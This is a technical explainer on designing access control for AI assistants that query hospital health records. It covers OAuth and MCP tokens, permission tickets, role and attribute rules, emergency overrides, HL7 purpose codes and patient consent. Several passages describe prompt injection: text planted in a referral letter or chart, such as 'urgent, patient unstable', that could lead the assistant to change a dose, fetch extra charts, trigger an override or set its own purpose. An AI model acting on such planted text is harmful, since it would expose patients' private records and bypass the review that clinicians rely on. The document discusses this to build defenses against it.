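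Most conversations with an assistant last longer than ten minutes, so the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. Oracle offers two kinds. An `online_access` token stops working when the user logs out or her session ends. An `offline_access` token lasts until someone revokes it or the application leaves it unused for more than three months. The cardiologist's assistant needs only an `online_access` token, because she is at her desk when it runs. An agent that prepares summaries overnight needs an `offline_access` token. A thief who obtained that token could keep it from expiring by using it at least once every three months, although many servers also require the application's secret to exchange it.

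Replacing the refresh token at each use makes theft easier to detect, because a stolen copy and the original cannot both keep working. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires this for applications that cannot store a secret securely, such as those that run entirely on a user's device. Oracle's server does not return a new refresh token, so the application keeps the original.

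When a hospital dismisses a clerk, it will want to immediately stop the assistant from retrieving patient data for him. Revoking his refresh token prevents new access tokens from being issued, but a gateway that checks only signature and expiry will accept his current one until it expires. The gateway can close this gap by checking the token with the authorization server on every request, which adds a network call. If tokens last 570 seconds, many hospitals could reasonably accept the gap. A service account's secret doesn't expire unless the hospital sets a limit, and replacing it interrupts every user of the assistant.

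### Carrying the user's identity through an MCP server

MCP adds another server between the assistant and the EHR. The assistant calls a tool on the MCP server, which then sends the FHIR query. The cardiologist has signed in to the assistant, and her identity has to reach the MCP server too.

Authorization is optional in the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, so a hospital should not assume that an MCP server checks tokens at all. For servers that do check them over a network, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the assistant to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server to reject tokens meant for any other. The server also must not pass the assistant's token on to the systems behind it. If it did, the FHIR server might treat the token as the MCP server's own, or as one that had already been checked.

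The MCP server therefore needs a second token for the FHIR server, and the rules don't specify whose authority it should carry. The easiest choice is a service account that can read every chart. That would comply with the ban on forwarding tokens but recreate the confused deputy problem, because the FHIR server again could not distinguish the clerk's requests from the cardiologist's.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, avoids this. The MCP server authenticates itself to the hospital's authorization server, presents the token that identifies the cardiologist, and requests a new one for the FHIR server. The authorization server can check that she may use this tool, then issue a token that lists her as the subject and the MCP server as the party acting for her, and that grants no more access than the query needs. The gateway can then apply her permissions, and the audit log can record both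 identities.

A related extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles sign-in across a whole organisation, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that it was stable. When a user signs in to her employer's identity provider, the assistant obtains a signed statement and exchanges it for an access token to a particular MCP server. According to Archestra, a software vendor, the statement names the user, the application acting for her, the target server and the permitted scopes. The identity provider can grant or refuse access by group and role, so a hospital could refuse its billing clerks any access to a clinical MCP server. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. The early servers came from companies such as Asana, Figma and Linear, and none of the servers named at launch was an EHR.

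MCP also lets an assistant widen its access during a session. If the assistant calls a tool that its token does not cover, the server can reply with the scopes that tool requires, and the assistant can request a new token. This would suit the clerk, who could begin with claims alone and request a clinical document only when the insurer wanted one. But under MCP's rules, the assistant should request the new scopes together with the earlier ones, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. Its access therefore grows during the session. A hospital that wants to reduce the clerk's access again after the appeal has to end the session or have its authorization server refuse the combined request.

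### Permission Tickets for records held elsewhere

All these arrangements work only if the user can sign in where the records are. The cardiologist's assistant may need the results of a test the patient had at the hospital across town, where the cardiologist has no account.

SMART Permission Tickets, a draft from the Argonaut Project, addresses this case. Version 0.1.0 is dated 5 August 2026. The project, an industry group that develops uses of FHIR, hopes to bring the draft to HL7 for standardization if early experience is good. A trusted issuer checks the facts behind a request, such as the patient's identity and the requester's authority, and signs a ticket that states them. The assistant presents the ticket to the other hospital through token exchange and receives an ordinary access token, with no user sign-in there.

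Argonaut Project's *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026) limits that token to access that the assistant requested, that the ticket, the ticket's type and the assistant's registration all permit, and that the hospital's own policy and systems support. A ticket for laboratory results and prescriptions would give access only to prescriptions if the second hospital did not release laboratory results. If the hospital's software does not recognise a limit in the ticket, it must reject the whole ticket, because ignoring the limit would release more than the issuer intended.

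The draft recommends that tickets for interactive use expire after one to four hours. An issuer can tie a ticket to one application's cryptographic key, so that a thief cannot redeem it from another application. The access token issued in exchange is still a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, unless the hospital adds a further safeguard. Issuers can also make tickets revocable, and a hospital must refuse a revocable ticket if it cannot check whether the ticket is still valid.

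For now the draft would be of little help to the cardiologist, because its four ticket types cover patients' access to their own records, access by people acting for a patient, and two kinds of request from insurers. One of the insurer tickets, for deciding claims, could reduce the clerk's work by letting the insurer fetch the evidence for the echocardiogram directly, under a ticket that ties the request to the claim. The draft does not distinguish between software that a person operates and an autonomous agent, and it leaves each hospital or network to decide whether to admit AI agents.

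The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* lists three open design questions. One is what must be in place before a hospital honours a ticket that authorizes the release of a restricted category of data. The project has not settled how reliably software must classify such records or how to ask the patient's permission.

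## Role rules, and what to do in an emergency

A signed token shows that a request comes from a billing clerk, but the gateway still needs a rule for what billing clerks may read. Hospitals mostly base these rules on people's jobs. Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles and assign roles to people. Most EHRs use some form of RBAC, according to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access control in patient records.

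### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Two researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, introduced role-based access control (RBAC) in 1992. NIST dates the first commercial products to 1994 and the national standard to 2004. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) provides the formal model behind that standard.

In the model, a permission is an operation on an object, such as reading laboratory results. One table assigns users to roles and another assigns permissions to roles. No permission goes directly to a user. When a user signs in, she opens a session and activates some or all of her roles. The permissions in session *s* are the union of the permissions of its active roles:

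perms(*s*) = ⋃ perms(*r*), for every role *r* active in *s*

Activating a second role can therefore only add permissions. Suppose the cardiologist also sits on the hospital's quality committee, whose members may read incident reports. If her session with the assistant activates only the cardiologist role, the assistant cannot fetch an incident report, although she could open one herself in another session.

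Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles beneath it. If "cardiologist" inherits from "physician", administrators need to list only the cardiologist's additional permissions. But an administrator who lets physicians read genetic results also gives that access to every specialty that inherits from "physician".

Separation of duties limits which roles one person can combine. A constraint consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, and no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. A looser version lets a user hold them but not activate *n* or more in the same session. For example, a hospital can ban anyone from holding both the role that proposes writing off a bill and the role that approves it. The looser version would let a clerk with both roles propose a write-off in one session and approve it in another. Even the stricter version works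 only if the EHR records who took each step. If a clerk and his supervisor both work through an assistant with a shared service account, the EHR records the same user for the proposal and the approval.

### A role for the assistant

The assistant needs its own role because software acting on a cardiologist's behalf should not do everything she may do. In the hypothetical hospital, the assistant may only read, and it may not read clinical notes until the hospital can filter them. The last two columns show what the gateway should permit when each person uses the assistant.

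| Permission | Cardiologist | Billing clerk | Assistant | Cardiologist using the assistant | Clerk using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read laboratory results | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read prescriptions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write prescriptions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read clinical notes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read claims and insurers' replies | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
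| Submit an appeal to an insurer | No | Yes | No | No | No |

In each of those columns, the gateway permits a request only if the user's role and the assistant's role both permit it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose the same principle for AI agents in general. Their framework checks every action against the agent's own identity and the authority a user has delegated to it. This check is added to an organisation's existing rules, so a hospital could keep its current role table.

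With a union, either role's permission would be enough. The clerk's assistant would have four of the six permissions instead of one, including access to laboratory results, so he could ask it for the patient's viral load. The cardiologist's assistant would have five instead of two, including permission to write prescriptions, so an instruction planted in a referral letter might lead it to change a dose.

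A hospital can end up with a union of permissions by accident, because the standard model combines roles that way. An administrator who wants to give the clerk the new tool may add "assistant" to the list of roles on the clerk's account. If that role carries the permissions in the table, the clerk gets all of them. The gateway should instead evaluate the two roles separately and allow a request only if both permit it, which requires one extra lookup.

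### What roles do well

Roles greatly reduce the number of permissions that people have to set and check. Hystad reports that Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway had 6,576 EHR users in October 2012. If a hospital of that size set permissions for each person across 150 record types, its administrators would maintain 986,400 entries. With 40 roles, they would maintain 6,000, plus a role assignment for each user. The head of the billing department could review the clerk role's 150 entries in one sitting and identify any errors. When a clerk moves to the admissions desk, an administrator changes one assignment.

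Role checks are also fast, because the gateway can keep the whole table in memory and doesn't have to query another system to check who is on duty or which patients have appointments.

### What roles leave out

The cardiologist's role lets her read laboratory results but does not specify whose. If she treats 1,500 patients a year in a hospital with 300,000 charts, the role also lets her read the results in the other 298,500. The formal model could restrict her to her own patients, since an object can be a single patient's chart. But the hospital would need a role such as "treats patient 4471" for every patient, and someone would have to update its members at each referral, admission and discharge.

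Coarser distinctions also multiply the number of roles. Suppose the hospital has 40 job roles, 12 departments and 3 sites, and wants a night nurse in cardiology at the north site to read only the charts of patients on that ward during that shift. Splitting the job roles by department gives 480 roles, splitting those by site gives 1,440, and splitting again into day, evening and night shifts gives 4,320. Many combinations will not exist in practice, but if a quarter do, the hospital has 1,080 roles and 162,000 entries to review. A hospital with Sørlandet's staff would have about six people per role. An attribute rule that compares the nurse's ward with the patient's at each request avoids this multiplication.

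Roles are also too coarse for the clerk when the insurer wants a single clinical note, because his role lets him open either all 60 notes or none.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) observes that hospitals often let staff open records freely and log access in the hope of detecting misuse later, because access policies are hard to write and maintain. A hospital that restricts access will sometimes refuse people with a legitimate need, so it has to give them a way to override the refusal.

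### Emergency override

An emergency override, often called "breaking the glass", gives users access that the normal rules refuse, but holds them accountable for using it. Hystad lists four common safeguards: a stated reason, re-entry of the user's password, a time limit, and access to only one part of the chart at a time, so the user must repeat the override to see more. Staff review the override afterwards.

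The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* marks HIPAA's emergency access procedure as "required", so a hospital cannot substitute an alternative, though it can for encryption. The rule does not define an emergency or prescribe an override button. A hospital should plan for gateway failures as well as medical emergencies. It can cover both with the EHR's own screens and an outage plan, and the rule does not require it to let an assistant override anything.

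Designers disagree about how much patient data an override should release. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) would release only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency, which its software infers from verified evidence. This limits the damage if someone abuses the override, but it relies on the software to identify the relevant records when the diagnosis may still be unknown. For a patient who arrives with a dangerous heart rhythm, the relevant record could be a note from an addiction clinic, because methadone can disturb heart rhythm.

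*Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) includes the permissions needed for foreseeable emergencies in a hospital's normal access rules. For example, an emergency department can predict that its physicians will need the medication list of any patient who arrives. A separate override can then cover whatever nobody anticipated.

### How often staff override the rules

EHRs in Norwegian hospitals typically have one override for emergencies only and a routine override for any legitimate need that the access rules don't cover. Users of the routine override usually pick a reason from a list.

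Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides, to learn which needs the normal rules had missed. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were ready-made or uninformative.

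Hystad gives override rates from Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), apparently based on the same logs. The logs cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used the routine override for 17% of record openings and the emergency override for 0.07%. Hystad also gives counts of 54,096 and 67, but these imply two different totals, so at least one of the percentages probably refers to patients rather than openings. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff used routine overrides for about 15% of the documents they opened.

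Hystad's own, more recent figures come from Sørlandet, which switched in October 2012 to a system that ties access to decisions about a patient's treatment, such as a referral or a planned appointment. An earlier simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, had predicted that such a system would save staff much of the time they spent unblocking records. Sørlandet's staff still overrode the rules 33,577 times in August and September 2013.

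| Reason selected | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Seven other routine reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |

The heaviest users were the hospital's 588 secretaries, who averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, or about 11,700 in total. Its senior physicians averaged 7.6. Many of the secretaries' overrides were for office work like the billing clerk's.

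### What frequent overrides reveal about the rules

Staff at Sørlandet use the override 550 times a day, which makes it part of ordinary work, most likely because the rules do not fit the work. Someone whose job is to prepare documents for insurers, for example, needs a permission for that task. The five most common reasons accounted for 87% of Sørlandet's overrides, so a few new rules might remove most of them.

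However, the reasons need checking before anyone turns them into rules. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason, and clinicians at Sørlandet told Hystad that a user can select the wrong one. "Internal control" may top the table partly because people found it convenient to select. A hospital that based a rule on that entry alone could permit snooping.

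A longer list of reasons also doesn't remove the need for staff to override the rules, though it makes the log more informative. Røstad recommended six additions to the list after studying the central Norwegian logs. Sørlandet's software already had equivalents for four of them, and its users still asked for more.

A low override rate does not prove that the rules are good, because any hospital could bring its rate to zero by opening every chart to everyone. Sørlandet gave its staff wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because they found frequent overrides cumbersome. The rate is informative only alongside a count of the charts each role can open.

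Connecting an assistant will probably increase refusals, because it may send several queries for each question and request records its user would never have opened. A hospital whose staff already override the rules thousands of times a month should fix the rules before putting them in the gateway.

### When the gateway refuses the assistant

Suppose patient 4471 arrives unconscious at 3 a.m. with a dangerous heart rhythm. The doctor on duty is a temp whose role lets her see prescriptions and the emergency department's notes, but not notes from other departments. She asks the assistant what the patient is taking. The patient gets methadone from the addiction clinic, and this is recorded only in the clinic's note.

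The assistant should begin its answer by stating that it could not read everything, with a sentence such as "I could not read notes from other departments." Otherwise, a list of prescriptions without the methadone would look complete, and the doctor might stop looking for a drug as the cause.

The assistant should also report which role blocked the request, so the gateway has to return that information. If only the assistant's role forbids notes, as in the cardiologist's case, the user can open the note in the EHR without an override. If the user's own role forbids it too, as here, she needs an override. The assistant can offer a link to the EHR's override screen with the patient already filled in. The doctor then decides whether to override, states her reason and confirms her identity.

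An override changes what the doctor may read, but it need not change the assistant's role. The gateway allows the assistant to read only what both the doctor's permissions and its own role permit, so it still cannot read notes after she breaks the glass. She reads the clinic's note on her own screen, and neither that note nor the rest of the newly opened chart enters the model's context.

A refusal shown to the clerk should reveal less. "Your role does not cover laboratory results" is safe because it would be true of any patient, whereas "You may not see the HIV result" reveals that the patient has an HIV result, which the rule was meant to hide.

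The assistant should never invoke an override itself. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish between information that an agent may consider and the authority to act on it. A blood pressure of 60 over 30 in the chart is good evidence of an emergency, but it doesn't authorise anyone to open a restricted note. They require explicit approval from the user or a designated reviewer to widen an agent's permissions for a sensitive operation. Without that requirement, anyone who can get a document into the chart could try to make the model invoke an override by writing "urgent, patient unstable" in it.

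Automatic overrides would also undermine review. Røstad and Edsberg found that vague reasons made the log useless for detecting misuse. A language model would write a fluent, specific reason whether or not there was an emergency, and a reviewer would have no one to ask about it.

The hospital can enforce this prohibition without relying on the model. It can leave the override out of the functions the assistant offers and make the EHR require a fresh password or a tap of the doctor's badge, which the model cannot supply.

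### The objection about delay

The doctor in this example has a dying patient, yet she must read a message, follow a link and type a reason. An assistant that detected the emergency could have fetched the note already. Røstad's thesis supports this objection by putting the availability of information ahead of privacy in a crisis. Hystad adds that most safety-critical systems deny access when in doubt, while health care grants it.

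Automatic override works poorly because emergencies are a tiny share of refusals. Sørlandet's 33,577 overrides can serve as a sample of the cases in which normal rules stopped somebody. An assistant that recognised 99% of the 180 cases recorded as emergencies, and mistook only 2% of the others for emergencies, would override the rules correctly 178 times and wrongly 668 times. Nearly four in five of its overrides would be wrong. The true number of emergencies may be higher, since some staff probably chose another reason in a hurry, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

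A hospital can also shorten the delay by giving emergency physicians standing access to the records they predictably need, including medication that other clinics dispense, so that the system doesn't refuse those requests. For the remaining cases, it can replace the password with a badge tap and let the physician choose "emergency" now and explain later. The clinicians in Hystad's study ranked the number of keystrokes among their main complaints. Hystad did not time the override, so a hospital should do so with its own staff before launch.

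Making an override feel like an accusation can also harm patients. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they needed for their work. The override screen should therefore tell doctors plainly that they are allowed to use the override.

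## Attribute rules: care relationship, purpose, sensitivity and consent

A role identifies someone as a cardiologist but doesn't show whether she is treating the patient whose results she wants. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) lets a rule use such facts. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that grants or denies each request by checking the attributes of the user and the record, along with current conditions, against a set of policies. An attribute is a name with a value, such as `department = cardiology`. A job role is also an attribute, so role-based access control (RBAC) is roughly a special case of ABAC.

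Attribute rules don't name individuals. When a new cardiologist joins, the existing rules apply to her once the hospital records her job and appointments, which it would do anyway.

### One rule as a formula and as code

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, divide a rule into conditions on the user, conditions on the record, conditions on the circumstances, and the operations it allows. Here is a rule that lets cardiologists read laboratory results and prescriptions for their own patients. In it, u is the user, r the record, a the action and c the circumstances, and ∧ means "and":

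```
permit(u, r, a, c)  if
    role(u) = cardiologist
  ∧ type(r) ∈ {Observation, MedicationRequest}
  ∧ patient(r) ∈ current_patients(u)
  ∧ a = read
  ∧ purpose(c) = treatment
```

Every condition has to hold. A policy usually contains many such rules, and a request needs only one of them to permit it.

The same rule in Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed and released as open source, looks like this:

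```
permit (
  principal in Role::"cardiologist",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
)
when {
  ["Observation", "MedicationRequest"].contains(resource.recordType) &&
  principal.currentPatients.contains(resource.patient) &&
  context.purpose in Purpose::"TREAT"
};
```

In Cedar, the user is the principal, the record is the resource and the circumstances are the context. `TREAT` is HL7's code for treatment, and `in` accepts `TREAT` or any narrower code the hospital has listed under it.

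The table applies this rule to four requests for laboratory results.

| Request | Cardiologist? | Current patient? | Purpose is treatment? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist, patient 4471, appointment today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Same cardiologist, patient 5208, no appointment | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Billing clerk, patient 4471, refused claim | No | No | No, payment | Deny |
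| Overnight job collecting results to train a model | No | No | No, model training | Deny |

A role rule would have allowed the request for patient 5208, even if an instruction hidden in a referral letter had triggered it. The attribute rule blocks the request, but a hidden instruction could still cause the model to retrieve the charts of her other current patients.

The clerk needs a separate rule that lets him open a single note if the insurer has requested it for a claim he is handling. HL7 has a purpose code for this, `CLMATTCH`, which covers clinical evidence that supports a request for payment. Once the hospital lets the assistant read notes, it could fetch that note for him.

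### When no rule matches, and when two rules disagree

The gateway refuses the training job simply because no rule permits it, a principle known as default deny. If an administrator forgets to write a permission, somebody complains within a day, but with a gateway that permitted everything not forbidden, a forgotten prohibition could let records leak for years before anyone found out.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule lets treating clinicians read laboratory results and another forbids the release of any result that the patient has asked the hospital to restrict. If patient 4471 has restricted her HIV viral load, both rules match when the cardiologist requests it. The gateway withholds the result under deny-overrides and releases it under permit-overrides. Under first-match, which Neupane and colleagues use, the gateway applies whichever matching rule comes first in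 the file, so an administrator who reorders the file can change who sees the result.

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), an older policy standard that many health record systems build on, lets the policy's author choose how to resolve conflicts between rules, while Cedar always uses deny-overrides, in which any applicable prohibition overrides every permission. Deny-overrides is safer for confidentiality, but a careless prohibition can block access that clinicians need. For example, if a policy forbids access to every record with an HIV label, a cardiologist can't see the antiretroviral she needs to check for interactions unless the exception is written into the prohibition itself, because no other rule can restore her access.

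### Permit, but mask

Some requests should be granted only in part. In these cases, the decision point can permit the request with an obligation, which is an instruction the gateway must carry out. For example, the clerk may read the patient's claims, but they include bills for the viral load test and the addiction clinic. A rule can permit his search and oblige the gateway to mask the diagnosis, procedure and provider's name on every claim except the one he is appealing.

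XACML returns obligations as part of the decision and requires the gateway to refuse access if it cannot carry one out. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", with a list of the policies that determined the decision. A hospital that uses Cedar can add an annotation to a policy, such as `@obligation("mask-other-claims")`, and program the gateway to look for it. Cedar ignores these annotations when it evaluates a request, so a gateway that misses one will send the clerk the claims unmasked. The gateway's code also needs to refuse the request if it doesn't recognize an annotation.

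### Where the attributes come from and how they fail

NIST points out in its guidance on attributes that a wrong attribute value leads to the wrong access decision, whether the cause is complacency, error, delay or malice. The gateway should fetch each attribute from the system that maintains it.

| Attribute | Trusted source | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Job role | Staff directory, through the signed token | A clerk who moved to admissions keeps his old role |
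| Care relationship | Appointment, admission and on-call systems | Today's additions and covering doctors are missing |
| Working hours | Staffing system | The comparison breaks at midnight |
| Purpose | The assistant's registration with the hospital | The assistant sends whichever purpose works |
| Sensitivity | Security labels in the EHR | The label is missing or wrong |
| Patient's consent | Consent register | A paper form is still waiting for someone to enter it |

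Appointment lists go out of date quickly. If the gateway copies the list at midnight and the receptionist adds two of the cardiologist's 14 patients that morning, the gateway will refuse the cardiologist's requests for those two. It could query the appointment system on every request, but then no assistant would work when that system was down. A reasonable compromise is to refresh the copy every few minutes and use the latest one during an outage. NIST likewise recommends keeping a recent set of attributes for emergencies.

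The rule also has to define when a care relationship ends. The cardiologist will need to read results that come back after the visit, so her access has to continue for a while. If she sees 1,500 patients a year, once each, and keeps access for 90 days, she can reach about 370 charts at any given time. That is many more than the 14 in today's clinic, but a small fraction of the hospital's 300,000.

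Cross-cover is harder because a colleague looks after her patients on Saturday, but his name is on none of their appointments. The gateway would refuse him access to the charts of the patients most likely to need him that day. The rule can instead give the doctor on call access to the whole team's patients, about 4,400 charts for a team of 12 with similar workloads. This still fails if two doctors swap shifts and nobody updates the rota.

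Conditions on working hours cause a simpler error. A rule that checks `19:00 <= now && now <= 07:00` never admits a night nurse, because no time of day is both after 7 p.m. and before 7 a.m. Comparing full dates and times fixes this, but a nurse still finishing her notes at 7:20 loses access unless the rule allows some time after the shift.

Purpose is the weakest attribute, because no system records why somebody wants a chart. If the assistant fills in the purpose itself, its developer will discover that the treatment code `TREAT` works and send it with every request. The hospital should instead fix the permitted purposes when it registers each application. A billing assistant registered only for payment then cannot obtain anything under a treatment rule, even if it sends `TREAT`. This does not stop a vendor from retrieving results for treatment and later training a model on its stored copies,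 because the training involves no new request.

None of these attributes should come from text that the model writes. The model can safely fill in which patient and test to look up, because the gateway checks both against the rules. But if it can also fill in `role`, `on_call` or `purpose`, a sentence in a referral letter may supply the value. The gateway should discard these fields from the assistant's request and set them from the token and its own lookups.

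### Purpose codes for AI

HL7 maintains a shared list of purposes so that a request from one system means the same thing in another. HL7's *PurposeOfUse* (2024) arranges them as a tree, with broad purposes such as treatment, payment, operations and research near the top. HL7's *CodeSystem v3-ActReason* defines the three narrower codes that concern AI.

| Code | Broader code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
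| `TREATDS` | `TREAT` (treatment) | Applying algorithms, such as AI, to reach a treatment decision |
| `PMTDS` | `HPAYMT` (payment) | Applying algorithms, such as AI, to reach a payment decision |
| `MLTRAINING` | `HOPERAT` (operations) | Using information to train a machine learning model |

*Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post on the thinking of HL7's security working group, explains that separate codes let a hospital or a patient allow one use and refuse another. Patient 4471 might accept AI in decisions about her treatment but not in decisions about payment. A hospital could also block `MLTRAINING` for a whole dataset, or check each patient's choice before adding a record to the training data. In the approach the post describes, the access system grants purposes to particular software and logs each use.

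The patient's choice takes effect only if requests carry the right code. If she refuses `TREATDS` but the cardiologist's assistant labels its queries `TREAT`, the gateway will find no conflict and send the data. HL7's definition also leaves it unclear whether fetching and summarising six creatinine values counts as reaching a decision. The simplest policy is to assign `TREATDS` to everything the cardiologist's assistant requests, and to tell patients that refusing it prevents the assistant from accessing their charts.

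The tree has a trap in it. HL7 states that a narrower code implies the broader code above it, so model training counts as healthcare operations. A hospital that permits access for operations, perhaps for its quality reports, may therefore also admit the training job. (HL7's arrangement does not settle whether HIPAA would treat a given training project as operations.) The hospital can close the gap with a prohibition:

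```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.purpose in Purpose::"MLTRAINING" }
unless { resource.trainingConsent };
```

This version can still release records without the patient's consent. When Cedar cannot evaluate a policy, it ignores that policy and decides from the rest. If a record has no `trainingConsent` attribute because nobody asked the patient, Cedar skips the prohibition and allows access under the broad permission for operations. The last line should read `unless { resource has trainingConsent && resource.trainingConsent }`, which treats a missing answer as a refusal. Cedar's validator can catch the mistake in advance if the hospital has declared the attribute as optional.

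### Recording what the patient agreed to

HIPAA lets a hospital use records for treatment, payment and operations without the patient's consent. A patient can ask for a restriction, but the hospital can usually decline. However, if the patient paid for a service in full and asks the hospital not to tell her insurer about it, the hospital generally has to comply. If she paid for the viral load test herself and made that request, the clerk's assistant must keep the result out of the appeal. Consent rules also matter where state law requires consent, or where the hospital has promised patients a choice about model training.

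FHIR has a record type for these choices, called Consent. Under release 4 of FHIR, a refusal of model training would include this fragment, shown without the address of the code list:

```
"provision": {
  "provision": [{
    "type": "deny",
    "purpose": [{ "code": "MLTRAINING" }]
  }]
}
```

The inner block is an exception to the general policy in the patient's consent form. Similar exceptions can specify a person, a period, a type of record or a security label.

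Release 5 added another record type, Permission, which is closer to a policy language. Each of its rules permits or denies particular uses of certain data and can carry limits that resemble obligations. The record also specifies how to combine the rules, such as by deny-overrides. HL7 published Permission as an early draft, so a hospital should check whether its EHR supports it before designing around it. With either record type, patients' choices take effect only if the gateway retrieves the record and applies it to each request.

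### Addiction-treatment records

The note from the addiction clinic comes under a stricter federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, which covers federally assisted clinics and units that specialise in treating addiction. In a general hospital, it will often cover the addiction clinic but not the cardiology department. The clinic usually needs the patient's written consent to release her record outside the clinic, even for treatment.

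HHS relaxed these rules in 2024 and gave organisations until February 2026 to comply. A patient can now sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent can mostly handle them under HIPAA and does not have to store them separately. Nobody may use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without her specific consent or a court order. Counselling notes that a clinician keeps apart from the main record need separate consent.

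The gateway therefore needs two attributes for each such note: whether it came from a clinic that Part 2 covers, and which consent the patient has signed. If patient 4471 signed the general consent, the gateway can apply the ordinary rule about current patients to the cardiologist's request for the note. If she signed nothing, the gateway should refuse the cardiologist, the clerk and the training job.

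Part 2 also allows disclosure to medical staff in a genuine emergency when they cannot obtain the patient's consent. HL7 interprets this as a legal limit on the patient's right to refuse, not an override of her refusal. A hospital can therefore write a normal access rule for emergency treatment, separate from the emergency override. The clinic must still document each disclosure.

### When a patient's refusal has no effect

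A patient's refusal of access may have no effect without her knowing. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* describes a patient who tries to keep outside specialists from accessing her record by writing a rule that targets a department. If the specialists' accounts carry a different value for "department", or another rule takes precedence, the system stores her rule but never applies it. XACML compares rules only when a request arrives, so she gets no warning when she saves hers.

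The framework checks each new instruction before it takes effect. It rejects a refusal that would block the clinician who wrote the record, because clinicians always keep access to records they wrote. It also rejects an instruction that contradicts an active one for the same clinician and target, and it removes duplicates.

The researchers tested this on synthetic instructions, a tenth of which conflicted with others and a tenth of which were redundant. The check took 1.62 milliseconds on average for 25,000 instructions and 7.69 milliseconds for 100,000. Access decisions also became faster because fewer rules remained to evaluate. With 10,000 policies, they took 4.2 to 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 to 7.8 for a standard XACML system. With larger sets, the framework stayed below 7 milliseconds, while the standard system exceeded 10 to 15 in several tests. These savings are too small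 to matter much, so the main reason to use the framework is that refusals should work, but the tests did not measure whether they do.

The framework's formulas suggest that some refusals would still fail. Suppose patient 4471 lets the cardiologist see everything from her hospital stay in March, then denies the cardiologist access to one psychiatric note from that stay. The check detects contradictions only between instructions with the same target. The stay and the note are different targets, so it doesn't flag the conflict. When the cardiologist requests the note, the decision formula grants access if any active permission covers it, without considering refusals. The permission for the stay covers the note, so the cardiologist can see it.

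Adding one condition to the decision formula would repair this:

```
permit(u, r)  if
    some active permission for u covers r
  ∧ no active refusal for u covers r
```

The check before saving should likewise look for overlapping targets, then show the patient in plain words who will still be able to see the note. Changing her mind should also be easy. As designed, the framework rejects a refusal that contradicts her earlier permission, so she has to withdraw the permission first. A consent screen could withdraw the permission and record the refusal in one step.

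The framework's instructions name an individual clinician and a record or episode of care. They have no field for purpose, so a patient could not use them to refuse the use of their data for model training.

### Letting a model write the rules

Writing all these rules is slow, but language models can help as long as someone reviews the result. A model can draft rules from a written policy or infer them from past access decisions, which researchers call policy mining.

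More and Sural tested rule mining with ChatGPT and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote a set of rules, used it to decide which invented users could open which invented records, and asked the models to recover rules from those decisions. With 225 decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect. ChatGPT did poorly on three of the five cases, and the researchers dropped it.

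They then raised the number of decisions to between 500 and 5,000, about a tenth of them permissions. The table shows results for the better of two prompts, the one that asked the model to reason step by step. Precision and recall are calculated for permissions, so low precision means the model's rules let in people whom the original rules kept out.

| Decisions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, precision / recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision / recall |
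|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.15 |

At 4,000 decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules would wrongly permit roughly 1,100 accesses. Low recall is also a problem, because it means refusing people who need the records. The results may overstate the models' performance, since the researchers reran a prompt after a poor result and kept the better answer. A hospital's policy would also be larger than any of those tested, even before anyone adds an attribute.

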